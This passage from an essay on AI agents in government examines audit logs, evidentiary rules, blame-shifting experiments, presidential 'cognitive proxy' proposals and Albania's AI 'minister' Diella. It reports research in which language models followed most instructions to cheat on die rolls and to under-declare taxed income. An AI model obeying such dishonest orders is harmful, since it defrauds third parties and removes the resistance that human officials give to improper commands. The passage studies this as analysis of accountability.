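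The committee did not recommend adopting even this version. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, reported that it put off action while it studied a survey of nearly 1,000 judges and organised a symposium. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project. Ontario may move sooner, as a committee there expected to have the text of its draft civil rules in November, according to Wilbur (2026) in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*.

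Rule 707 would matter less to the benefits claimants than its subject suggests, because it covers trials, and American courts usually review an agency's decision on the written record. It also applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. If the government offered the agent's assessment to prove that the patient no longer qualified, the rule might require an expert. If the patient offered the same assessment only to show why the agency had stopped her payments, she would not be relying on its accuracy, so the rule probably would not apply. The expert who designed any re-runs would normally present them in court, and the government's lawyers could cross-examine that expert about which files were changed and why.

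### Who controls the record

All of this depends on access to the log and the software, which the executive or its supplier usually controls. The British Post Office, a state-owned company, prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches over shortfalls recorded by its accounting software, Horizon. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Although Horizon was far simpler than an AI agent, the accused struggled to find such evidence because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, controlled the detailed data. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon.

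An agency decides much of what a log contains before anything goes wrong. *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) makes an accessible audit trail one of four principles for American state and local agencies. An agency could keep a trail that its own engineers can read but that omits the model's intermediate text. Some AI suppliers give customers only a summary of that text, so the agency may never have had the original.

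The agency also decides how long to keep the log, within any limits in public records law. If it deletes the log every 90 days, the hospital patient may lose the evidence before she finds a lawyer. An American federal court could tell a jury to assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the agency, but only with proof that the agency meant to deprive her of it. An automatic deletion setting makes that intent hard to prove, as with the Signal messages in the humanities grants case.

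A false record is also harder to challenge when the agency holds the evidence about it. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a working draft of another American rule, 901(c), for evidence that generative AI may have fabricated. The challenger would first need enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication, such as inconsistent timestamps or gaps in the record of who had held the file. Brinsa, a commentator on AI, argues that courts will come to depend on whoever holds a file's history. If the patient suspected that the agency had generated a tidier log after she complained, the agency would hold most of the evidence she needed. A copy kept outside the executive would make such a change easier to detect.

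#### Secrecy and privilege

Suppliers may refuse access to protect their trade secrets. In Houston, a school district used a private company's secret algorithm to rate teachers and could dismiss those with low scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they could not check their scores. The judge did not order the company to reveal its algorithm, but suggested that the district might have to stop using secret scores to dismiss people. A court could give a benefits agency the same choice between disclosing how its agent works and no longer using it.

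In the United States, the deliberative process privilege protects discussions that lead up to a government agency's decision, partly so that officials can give frank advice. An agency might claim that the privilege covers its AI agent's intermediate text. That claim seems weak, because the prospect of publication does not make software less frank. The claim would be stronger for an adviser's draft of the goal, which may show what the minister wanted more fully than any other document.

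National security claims are harder to overcome. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash sought the accident report, and the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it without showing it even to the judge. A victim's daughter obtained the declassified report almost fifty years later. It described maintenance failures and revealed little about the secret equipment on board. The government could withhold a log from an agent that screens visas or selects people for surveillance in the same way.

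Courts can sometimes force a leader to give up a record. In 1974 the Supreme Court ordered President Nixon to hand over White House tapes that a prosecutor had demanded, despite his claim of privilege. One tape that a court already held had a gap of eighteen and a half minutes. His secretary, Rose Mary Woods, testified that she might have erased part of it by accident, and technical experts found signs of at least five separate erasures.

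### Which of a witness's functions can an agent fill?

| What a witness can do | What the software can offer | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what happened | A log with exact times and wording | Deleted entries and conversations held elsewhere |
| Say how a similar case would have gone | Re-runs, often better than a witness's guess | The original model, data and settings |
| Give the reason for a decision | Text written at the time, checked by re-runs | Proof that the text matches the cause |
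| Say what the leader wanted | The written instruction | Private aims and anything said by phone |
| Reveal something nobody asked about | A confession, if the operator requires one | Willingness to act against the operator |
| Risk punishment for lying | Nothing | A personal reason to tell the truth |

An agent could therefore replace much of a caseworker's testimony, and it could provide better evidence than any caseworker about how the agency treated 40,000 people. It could not replace the testimony of an adviser who heard the minister explain the policy's real purpose, unless the minister had typed that explanation into the system.

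Evidence from the software can still help a committee question the remaining human witnesses. Without it, an official who launched the agent could say that overlooking hospital patients was a rare mistake. If re-runs show that the agent stops payments to 90% of claimants who have a recorded hospital stay and do not reply, the committee can ask whether anyone ran that test before the letters went out, and who saw the result.

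## Do people blame a leader less when a machine did the work?

Voters can blame the minister for the agent's mistakes without the evidence a committee would need to show that the minister was at fault. Their blame may be the only penalty if the courts cannot hold anyone personally liable. Researchers have measured how far people excuse someone who hands a harmful decision to another person and, more recently, whether they excuse someone who hands it to a machine as much.

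### Handing the choice to a person or a die

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had students in Zurich play a game in groups of four, with points worth three Swiss francs each. One player, the decider, could split 20 points evenly, or keep nine, give nine to a deputy and leave one each for two recipients. The decider could also hand the choice to the deputy. One recipient could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

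When deciders chose the unfair split themselves, recipients took an average of 4.27 points from them. When the deputy chose it, recipients took 1.31 points from the decider and 3.96 from the deputy. Delegating cut the decider's punishment by about 69%. Many deciders seem to have expected this, because 56% delegated when recipients could punish, compared with 17% when they could not.

This protection persisted in two variations of the game. In one, deciders could get the unfair split only by delegating, and recipients still took just 1.53 points from them. In the other, players repeated the game for ten rounds with changing partners, and recipients did not become harsher towards deciders who delegated.

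A further variation replaced the deputy's choice with a computerised die, which picked the unfair split 40% of the time, about as often as the deputies had. Recipients took 4.64 points from deciders who chose the unfair split themselves and 2.98 when the die produced it, a reduction of 36%. That was about half the reduction deciders got by delegating to a person. Like the die, an AI agent can't be punished, but it seems to weigh reasons as a deputy does.

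Bartling and Fischbacher propose a measure of responsibility based on probability. Let p be the chance of the unfair outcome before anyone acts, and q the chance after the decider delegates. If delegating raised the chance and the deputy then chose the unfair split, the decider's share of responsibility is

(q − p) / (1 − p)

and the deputy has the rest. Chance cannot hold a share, so a decider who raises the risk by using a die is fully responsible for a bad result. Suppose people thought there was a 10% chance that the benefits agency would wrongly cut off hospital patients, and the minister's order raised it to 40%. If a caseworker then made the mistake, the minister's share would be a third. If people thought of the agent as a die, the minister would have all of it. This measure predicted punishment in the game better than measures based on outcomes or intentions did.

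*Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* objects that such games do not measure blame directly, because players may not consider an unequal split wrong and recipients might just want to take points from richer players. The objection is weaker here because the decider and the deputy each ended up with nine points, yet recipients took at least three times as much from whichever of them had made the choice.

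Voters may react to officials in a similar way. Bertelli and Van Ryzin (2020), in *Heuristics and political accountability in complex governance*, asked 1,105 US adults about federal small-business loans and agricultural inspections. When respondents could identify the administrator responsible, they tended to blame the incumbent politician less and were more willing to vote for them. A minister who replaces the administrator with an AI agent could lose this protection, unless voters blame software as readily as they blame a person.

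### Handing the choice to a machine

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) compared human and machine delegates in an experiment with 149 people in Germany. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was another participant in one group and an algorithm in the other, and both made mistakes at the same rate. The person whose bonus was at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to 40 units (€4).

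On average, participants gave a small reward even for failures. They gave 12.96 units to someone whose machine had failed and 8.53 to someone who had failed without delegating. In the group with human delegates, the figures were 8.26 and 7.29. Only the difference in the machine group was statistically significant. Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment.

However, a significant result in one group and not in the other does not prove that the groups differ. After a failure, using a machine earned delegators an extra 4.43 units and using a person earned them an extra 0.97, a difference of 3.46 units, or about 35 cents. The published significance levels imply a margin of error of roughly five units either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

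Human delegates also gave surprisingly little protection in the German experiment, though they had given a lot in Zurich. This is probably because the German delegators gained nothing from a failure, so there was little to punish them for. A minister who makes an honest mistake with an agent is closer to the German case, while one who uses an agent to save money at claimants' expense is closer to the Zurich case.

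Choosing to delegate does not in itself seem to offend people. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants were about as generous to a partner who had chosen to let a language model decide (0.53 on an index of generous behaviour) as to one whom a model had replaced at random (0.55).

### Does delegating to AI make people less honest?

Delegation can also change how the person giving the orders behaves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues ran 13 experiments with participants in the United States for *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). In the first, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned a cent for every point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest.

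In one experiment, some participants had software report die rolls for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it. About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule for each possible roll, about half when they chose example data to train the software, and only about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". Köbis and colleagues argue that people find it easier to ask for a lie when they do not have to state it explicitly.

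Setting the dial is the closest match to a minister setting a goal and leaving the means to an agent. But the 15% figure partly reflects the design, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and choosing the one next to it counted as partial cheating.

AI agents usually take written instructions, and written instructions produced less cheating. When 390 participants wrote instructions for both a person and a language model, they said that about 25% of their instructions asked for dishonesty. There was no clear evidence that they asked the model to cheat more than the person. In a later experiment, participants could hide earnings from a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

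Machines and people differed much more in how often they obeyed. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed 98% of instructions to cheat fully on the die rolls, and Llama 3.3 followed 79%. In the tax experiment, the models obeyed about 60% of the time. Human agents obeyed about 25% to 40% of such instructions across the two tasks, even though refusing cost them money. This supports O'Keefe and colleagues' forecast that AI agents will resist improper orders less than officials do.

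These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The most effective safeguard was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's instructions. That would help a minister who feared staff might misuse an agent, but one who wanted the agent to cheat would leave the ban out.

Delegating to machines can also improve behaviour. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a game in which a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. People who delegate in that game suffer if the group fails, whereas those in the die-roll experiments profited from lying. A minister could face either kind of incentive.

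### How citizens judge governments that use AI

Survey experiments on public bodies have produced conflicting results. For *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands. Respondents held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by humans. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal may have made them unusually alert to such harm, so the result might not hold elsewhere.

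In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, 1,098 Chinese citizens blamed government authorities less for administrative errors when AI had made or assisted the decision. They blamed the authorities more when they learned how deserving the victims were. A newspaper profile of the woman in hospital could therefore bring back some of the blame that the minister avoided by using an agent.

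The two surveys may not contradict each other. One asked about discrimination and the other about administrative errors, and people can hold an organisation responsible without being angry with it. Feier and colleagues cite research by Yochanan Bigman and others in which people were less outraged by an algorithm's discrimination than by a person's. Citizens might hold an agency fully responsible for what its algorithm did but care less about punishing the agency.

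#### When relying on a machine increases blame

Officials can also be blamed for failing to use their own judgement. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, described a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. Depending on the version, the judge decided alone or after advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

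In their first experiment, which pooled two US samples, respondents blamed the judge about 9 points more on a 100-point scale when the judge followed the algorithm than when the judge decided alone. They also blamed the judge about 6 points more when the judge rejected the algorithm's advice to jail the driver. Advice from a probation officer had much the same effect. Respondents put some blame on the algorithm too, but this did not reduce the judge's share.

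In a second experiment, with 1,423 people, the effects were in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance. In that experiment, the belief that the judge should have relied more on their own judgement accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in blame for following the algorithm, although Ozer and colleagues warn that this estimate is not very robust. The extra blame in the first experiment did not make respondents less willing to vote for the judge.

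A minister who lets an agent decide cases with no official involved has given up more judgement than this judge, who still made the final decision, and that could make voters angrier. But people expect a judge to consider each case personally, and few expect a minister to read 40,000 benefit files.

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) found a smaller effect in the same direction. Participants divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser on a scale where 50 meant equal shares and higher scores put more on the adviser. When the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average score was 37.8 if a human had written it and 35.7 if an AI had. According to the published version, people punished the decision-maker equally in both cases.

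#### Other people still absorb more blame than machines

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) includes a scenario much closer to the benefits agent, in which a person sets a harmless goal and an AI uses illegal means to reach it. Participants blamed the AI more than the person. When the researchers added the AI's human developer to the story, participants lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

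Similarly, respondents in the Dutch survey held a public body more responsible when it had developed the algorithm itself than when an outside company had. This suggests that using an outside supplier might protect a minister from blame more than using an agent does.

Making the software seem human may narrow this difference. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* describes an experiment in which participants read about real AI failures, such as racist photo labels. Some also learned the AI's name, age, height and hobby. Participants who thought the AI had a more human-like mind tended to blame it more, and to blame the company less when they had to divide the blame. Albania's "minister" Diella and Abu Dhabi's "AI public servant" could have a similar effect, though the experiment did not test whether people would also blame a political leader less.

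A clear explanation of how the software works may have little effect on blame. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) found that such an explanation made no difference to how much people blamed the AI, its developers or its users.

Research outside government is also mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one study in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers made mistakes, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

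### Do leaders lose credit for good results?

Delegators in the German puzzle experiment lost no credit when the task succeeded. Participants gave 27.00 units to someone whose machine had succeeded and 23.78 to someone who had succeeded alone. When the delegate was a human, the amounts were 20.94 and 20.28. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The advice experiment also suggests that people give a machine little credit. When someone had followed advice to be generous, participants assigned the adviser 37.5 points of responsibility if a human had written the advice and 35.0 if an AI had. The decision-maker therefore kept slightly more responsibility for the good deed after using AI than after using a human adviser. The difference is tiny, and responsibility for a generous act is only a rough measure of political credit.

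Neither experiment involved a politician. If software made payments faster, voters might credit the minister just as they would if staff had done it, or they might credit the software instead. The evidence gives no strong reason to expect them to credit the software.

### Why an election could turn out differently

Most of these experiments asked people to judge one decision, and even the ten rounds in Zurich repeated the same small dispute over a few francs. The benefits agent made 1,200 mistakes. Voters who could forgive a single error might treat that many as proof that nobody had tested the agent.

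Participants also got a neutral account, with no opposition party telling them the minister had ignored warnings and no government spokesperson blaming a supplier. The way people hear about a decision can change their view of it. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports that people tend to view AI more favourably after thinking about the flaws in human decisions. A minister accused of 1,200 errors would therefore have good reason to talk first about the mistakes caseworkers used to make.

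Rystrøm and colleagues' warning about transferring findings also applies here, because the systems studied differed from today's agents. Feier and colleagues used an algorithm that solved puzzles, and the judge in the American study received a recommendation. Ozer and colleagues ran their surveys in 2021 and 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. None of these experiments asked people to judge a minister who had given an agent a broad goal and left the rest to it.

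### How large is the effect?

The table includes only comparisons between a person and a machine or die in the same role.

| Study | Target of blame | Comparison | Effect of the machine or die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartling and Fischbacher | A player who delegated | Die or human deputy | More punishment: 2.98 points against 1.31, out of 7 |
| Feier and colleagues | A player who delegated | Algorithm or human delegate | More lenient by about 4% of the scale, possibly by chance |
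| *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* | A selfish decision-maker | AI or human adviser | 2 points more responsibility out of 100; equal punishment |
| Ozer and colleagues | A judge | Algorithm or probation officer | No significant difference |
| Alon-Barkat and colleagues | A public body | Algorithmic or human discrimination | No less responsibility |
| *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims’ deservingness information* | Government authorities | AI or human error | Less blame |

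For a public body in a democracy, using AI instead of an official probably changes blame very little. In the German and advice experiments, the differences were at most about 4% of the scale and went in opposite directions. The Chinese survey is the strongest evidence that a government can escape some blame this way, and the Zurich die study is the strongest evidence that a leader could attract more.

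When a human deputy chose the unfair split, the decider's punishment fell by more than two-thirds. A minister who mainly wanted to avoid blame for stopping people's benefits would probably do better to leave the decision to a named official than to an AI agent.

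## Can an executive take the credit while nobody is held responsible?

A named official may shield a minister from blame better than an AI agent does, but ministers also want voters to credit them for lower spending, quicker payments or a government that looks modern. A minister choosing between officials and AI agents therefore has to weigh the credit for success against the blame for failure.

### Credit claiming and blame avoidance

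The political scientist David Mayhew described credit claiming in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974). Politicians claim credit when they try to persuade voters that they personally caused something the voters like, such as a new bridge. The claim has to be believable, but a minister who ordered a programme and launched it on television can meet that requirement without having seen the software that runs it.

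R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians usually care more about escaping blame than earning credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. The strategies he lists include passing the buck, finding a scapegoat and giving up discretion. In *Automatic Government* (1988) he studied an early example of giving up discretion, laws that raise pensions every year by a formula tied to prices. Politicians don't have to defend the cost of each increase, but they can't take credit for it either. An AI agent could let a leader claim credit by announcing the goal in person, while leaving the unpopular details to the software.

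Christopher Hood's *The Blame Game* (2011) argues that people blame someone when they think a harm could have been avoided and that a particular person was responsible for it. Hood groups the ways of escaping blame into three kinds, which are arguing about what happened, handing the task to others, and choosing procedures that leave little room for judgement. A minister could use all three after the benefits agent's 1,200 wrongful stops, by calling them a software fault, pointing to the agency that ran the agent, and saying that the agent treated everyone alike.

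Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, illustrated the imbalance between credit and blame in a November 2026 speech published in Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (2026). He complained that one failed hospital operation becomes a public scandal while 60,000 successful ones are not news. He then claimed credit for a fall in the share of public purchasing procedures that involved direct negotiation without competition, from 31% in 2012, shortly before his party took office, to 2.4% last year.

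Leaders can also earn credit by repairing a failure. Morris Fiorina argued in *Congress* (1977) that American legislators gained from setting up federal agencies and gained again when they rescued constituents from those agencies' mistakes. A minister could earn credit this way by announcing that she has personally ordered the agency to restore the hospital patient's payments.

### A small model of the leader's choice

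Suppose an agent succeeds with probability 0.8. A success is worth 10 to the leader, in votes or reputation. A failure costs the leader 50 if he or she takes the blame and nothing if somebody else does, or if nobody does. These numbers are invented, though making a failure five times as heavy as a success fits Weaver's view of voters. If q is the chance that the leader takes the blame for a failure, the expected value of using the agent is

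0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × q × 50 = 8 − 10q

The agent is worth 3 to the leader when q is 0.5, 7 when q is 0.1, and −1 when q is 0.9. The leader breaks even when q is 0.8.

If caseworkers would succeed just as often and the leader would take the blame for half of their failures, the programme is worth 3 with staff. Replacing them with an agent that works no better helps the leader if it brings q, the share of failures blamed on the leader, below 0.5, and hurts the leader if it raises q above 0.5.

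In the same model, the public has a reason to care about q even when the agent works well. Suppose careful testing would raise the agent's chance of success from 0.8 to 0.9.

| Chance that the leader takes the blame (q) | Value at 80% success | Value at 90% success | What testing is worth to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | −1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

If the tests reduce the leader's payoff by 2, through expense or delay, a leader who expects to escape blame will skip them, and one who expects to take the blame will run them. But a leader who is almost sure to take the blame would do better to keep the caseworkers, because they are worth 3 to that leader and the tested agent is worth only 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. The agent is the better choice only if the tests reduce the payoff by less than 1.5.

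The model treats the programme as a single success or failure, whereas the benefits agent makes 38,800 correct stops and 1,200 wrong ones. It also assumes the leader gets all the credit, which is a fair simplification because experiments give little reason to expect voters to credit the software.

### Why blame might miss the leader

With fewer witnesses, opponents have to build their case from the instruction and the log, and the instruction may look harmless.

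A policy failure can also look like a technical one. In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic, and the exams regulator for England used a statistical formula to adjust the grades teachers had predicted. The formula lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, and the government abandoned it after protests. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results. But the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had directed the regulator to keep grades in line with earlier years, and the formula did so.

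Although the formula was blamed, the head of the regulator resigned and the government removed the education department's most senior civil servant. Williamson kept his post for another year. The two who left were senior officials, not caseworkers, and a minister who used an agent would still have senior officials who could take the blame.

Blame can also fall on no one even when people are still in the decision chain. In the US-Israeli war on Iran in 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) relays press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November. Palantir, whose Maven system helped the military strike its targets, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence,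 Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude model, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

In such a case, q may be low with or without an agent. A leader who already expects to escape blame for secret military operations has little more blame to avoid by removing the remaining officers.

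### Why blame might reach the leader

Subordinates create evidence, but they also absorb blame. Richard Ellis's *Presidential Lightning Rods* (1994) describes how cabinet members can draw public anger away from a president. Dwight Eisenhower's agriculture secretary, Ezra Taft Benson, took much of American farmers' anger in the 1950s, while Eisenhower stayed popular. Benson could draw this anger because farmers believed the policy was partly his.

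If a caseworker treats silence as proof, the minister can say that the caseworker misread a sensible order. That excuse is harder to believe when an AI agent does the same. The minister can instead blame the agency head for poor supervision, or the supplier for poor software, but both will reply that the minister set the goal and wanted it done quickly. There are fewer people between the order and the letter, and those who remain have strong reasons to blame those above them.

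The minister would be even more exposed if the agent had learned to decide as the minister would. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) expects AI to make this possible for American presidents. He is one of the three legal scholars who forecast that agents would obey where officials resist, and this prediction goes further than that one.

### The president's "cognitive proxy"

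Rozenshtein starts with a practical limit on the president's power. The nearly three million civilian employees the president commands can delay an order, misread it or not know what the president wants. Harry Truman joked in 1952 that Eisenhower would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove this limit by acting as a "cognitive proxy", a stand-in for the president's judgement throughout the executive branch.

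The White House would train a model on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts. Agencies would then run their memos and recommendations through it to check that they matched the president's priorities. A president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could produce a presidential "opinion" on any issue, from wetlands permits to the labelling of organic food. To keep the model accurate, aides would regularly show the president a sample of its decisions and feed the president's corrections back into it.

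In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation between the law professors Goldsmith and Rozenshtein, Rozenshtein describes an "oracle" that officials would have to consult before adopting a policy. He adds that most of the executive branch's work, by volume, is deciding individual cases about benefits, immigration or taxes. He thinks it would already be fairly easy to build a model that scores every asylum application, and that one president could set it to refuse nearly everyone and another to accept nearly everyone.

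If the benefits agent were a proxy for the minister, opponents could simply argue that it stopped the hospital patient's payments because it predicted that the minister would have wanted them stopped. They could quote the minister's speeches in its training data as evidence. They would have even better evidence if the minister had reviewed samples of the agent's decisions, because a minister who had approved all 50 stops for unanswered letters in a sample could hardly disown the next one.

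But a prediction of what someone would decide is not a decision by that person, and a leader can exploit the difference. Goldsmith cites an American attack on a suspected drug boat in September 2025, in which the military struck a second time. Donald Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. Goldsmith doubts a model could have predicted this. Rozenshtein concedes that Trump's preferences are unstable, and guesses that he would have favoured the strike as long as it caused him no trouble.

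If that guess is right, an accurate proxy would have to learn "do it unless I get blamed", and nobody can tell in advance which acts will bring blame. Afterwards the president can take credit for the popular decisions and call the others prediction errors. Proof that the president had reviewed similar cases would make this difficult, so a president who cares about blame has a reason not to review any.

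Goldsmith also suggests that a sensible president might want several models, some trained on the judgement of a trusted secretary of state or defence, or of someone lower down. That would bring expertise back into the system, and it would also let the president deflect blame again by saying that the secretary's model was wrong.

Goldsmith is very sceptical that the US government could build a full version within three to five years, and Rozenshtein agrees that it could not do so across the whole executive branch. But Rozenshtein claims that even a 10% gain in a president's control would matter a great deal.

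### Would a perfect proxy be democratic?

Rozenshtein sets out, and then rejects, a democratic argument for the proxy. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010) and *Seila Law* (2020), two cases about the president's power to dismiss officials, the Supreme Court stressed that the whole nation elects the president, who must oversee how officials carry out the law. If executive power gets its legitimacy from that election, then software that applied the president's preferences to millions of decisions would seem to maximize democratic accountability, because no unelected official could obstruct them.

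He calls this the absurd but logical conclusion of the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control everything the executive branch does. He thinks the premise is poor, and he values the delay, professional independence and expert dissent that the proxy would remove. These may protect the country against tyranny, even though they look like faults to anyone who wants efficient government.

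Goldsmith asks Rozenshtein why he speaks of dictatorship if the AI also obeys the law, since voters choose the president and not the bureaucracy. Rozenshtein replies that the question relies heavily on the AI obeying the law, and nobody is sure how to build such a system or whether Congress would insist on one. He also mentions a rival view of democracy, in which the president, Congress and the civil service together express what the public wants better than the president can alone. He admits that the argument then depends on what one thinks of the unitary executive.

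Regardless of how that dispute is resolved, the democratic argument is weak because it equates control with accountability. The proxy would make officials more responsive to the president without making him explain anything to anyone. Voters may have chosen him for his views on 20 or 30 issues, but they did not endorse his opinion on wetlands permits, because he had none until the model produced it. Nor can he explain that opinion to a committee, except by saying that it sounds like him.

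### Which effect is stronger?

The chance that a leader takes the blame for a failure has two parts. Somebody has to discover the failure, and the public then has to connect it to the leader. If d is the chance of discovery and a is the chance that blame for a discovered failure reaches the leader, then

q = d × a

Removing subordinates probably lowers d, because fewer people can disclose failures, and may raise a, because fewer people can take the blame. Suppose that with caseworkers d is 0.8 and a is 0.6, so q is 0.48. With an agent, d falls to 0.5 and a rises to 0.9, so q is 0.45. The leader is about as well off, with an expected value of 3.5 instead of 3.2. The public is worse off, because it learns of half the failures instead of four-fifths.

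How far d falls depends on the kind of harm. People notice when their benefits stop. It may take longer for anyone to notice that 1,200 of them share the same problem, but ombudsmen, charities and local politicians will hear from some of them. Someone whom an agent wrongly selects for surveillance or a tax audit may never know. A leader is therefore more likely to take credit without blame when the victims cannot see what happened to them or, like foreigners whose visa applications fail, cannot complain.

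The effect on the leader's share of the blame is less certain. In the experiments on blame, using a machine instead of a person changed that share only slightly in most cases, and not always in the same direction. Politicians who expect to be blamed can also influence their share in advance, by naming an official as the agent's owner or by buying the software from a well-known company.

### Elections as a penalty

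Even if voters blame the minister, an election is a blunt way to punish one administrative wrong, because each voter has a single vote with which to judge taxes, schools, wars and everything else. If each of the 1,200 wrongful stops turned four people against the government, it would lose 4,800 votes, or about one in 4,000 in an electorate of 20 million. An angry voter may also stay with the government because they think the opposition would be worse.

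Elections come every few years, usually long after the mistake, and a second-term American president will not face another. Voters can remove a government, but they cannot make the minister explain why an unanswered letter counted as proof. Nobody can tell from the result whether the benefits agent affected how people voted.

Voters may also reward the wrong things. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparation, although a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Testing how an agent treats people in hospital is a form of preparation, so a minister who compensates them generously after a scandal may earn more credit than one who prevented it.

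Elections hold ministers to account more effectively when failures are large, visible and easy to explain. If the agent stopped everyone's pension in the week before polling day, the minister would be in political trouble even without a court ruling.

### Albania's virtual minister

Albania seems at first to be the ideal test, because in September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella, a piece of software that appears as a young woman in traditional dress, would join his cabinet. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) explains that the state's information technology agency, AKSHI, had first used Microsoft and OpenAI technology to create Diella as a chatbot that helped people obtain documents from the government's online portal.

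Rama promised that Diella would gradually take over from ministries in deciding who wins public contracts, and that tenders would become "100% free of corruption". Procurement was a clever choice because Albanians have long complained about rigged tenders, the European Union expects the country to clean them up before it can join, and software has no relatives bidding for contracts.

#### Who was legally responsible

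Diella received the title of minister but not a minister's legal position. The Albanian constitution allows only people eligible for parliament to become ministers, which rules out software. The president's decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating Diella and for how it works. If Diella chose a corrupt bidder, Rama would be the person answerable in law.

Albania's arrangement formally makes the leader easier to blame, but the consequences depend on parliament, where Rama's Socialist Party won 83 of the 140 seats in 2025. A rule that names the responsible person does less to hold him accountable when his own party controls the body that could punish him, although it does prevent him from saying that the matter was somebody else's job.

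#### What Diella decides

More than a year later, Diella does not appear to award contracts. In October 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said that the use of AI in public procurement would begin within the autumn, according to Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi, Ibrahimaj* (2026). A government notice, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* (2026), gives the start date as "the coming autumn" in its headline but as the autumn of next year in its text. These conflicting dates make it hard to show that the government has missed its target.

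Rama's own statements changed too. In November, he told a peace forum in Paris that the aim was to carry out public procurement entirely with AI, as 24 Orë's *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje, Rama nga Parisi* (2026) reported. About a week later, in Tirana, he said the government was ready to start building the new electronic system. Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers, so companies would no longer have to collect paperwork, and would supervise the drafting of specifications, the calculation of price limits and the evaluation of bids. It was still "being prepared" for this work.

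Rama also said that humans would make the decisions. Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* quotes him as promising that losing bidders will be able to check the process by hand, sheet by sheet, and that a second avatar, Gjoni, will soon join Diella. So even if everything goes to plan, AI will not run tenders from end to end. There are good reasons to have humans decide, since a company that loses a large contract deserves to know who rejected it. But the arrangement could also help Rama avoid blame, because he could credit the technology for a clean tender and hold an official responsible for a corrupt one.

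Diella introduced the new purchasing model in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026).

#### The investigation of the agency that built it

AKSHI, the agency behind Diella, is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported on Diella's first anniversary. Gazeta Telegraf's *Pengmarrje dhe ryshfete në kuti vere/ Media evropiane* (2026) cites the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, on the scale of the inquiry. The allegations are about people, so prosecutors have not had to examine Diella's goals or interpret its logs.

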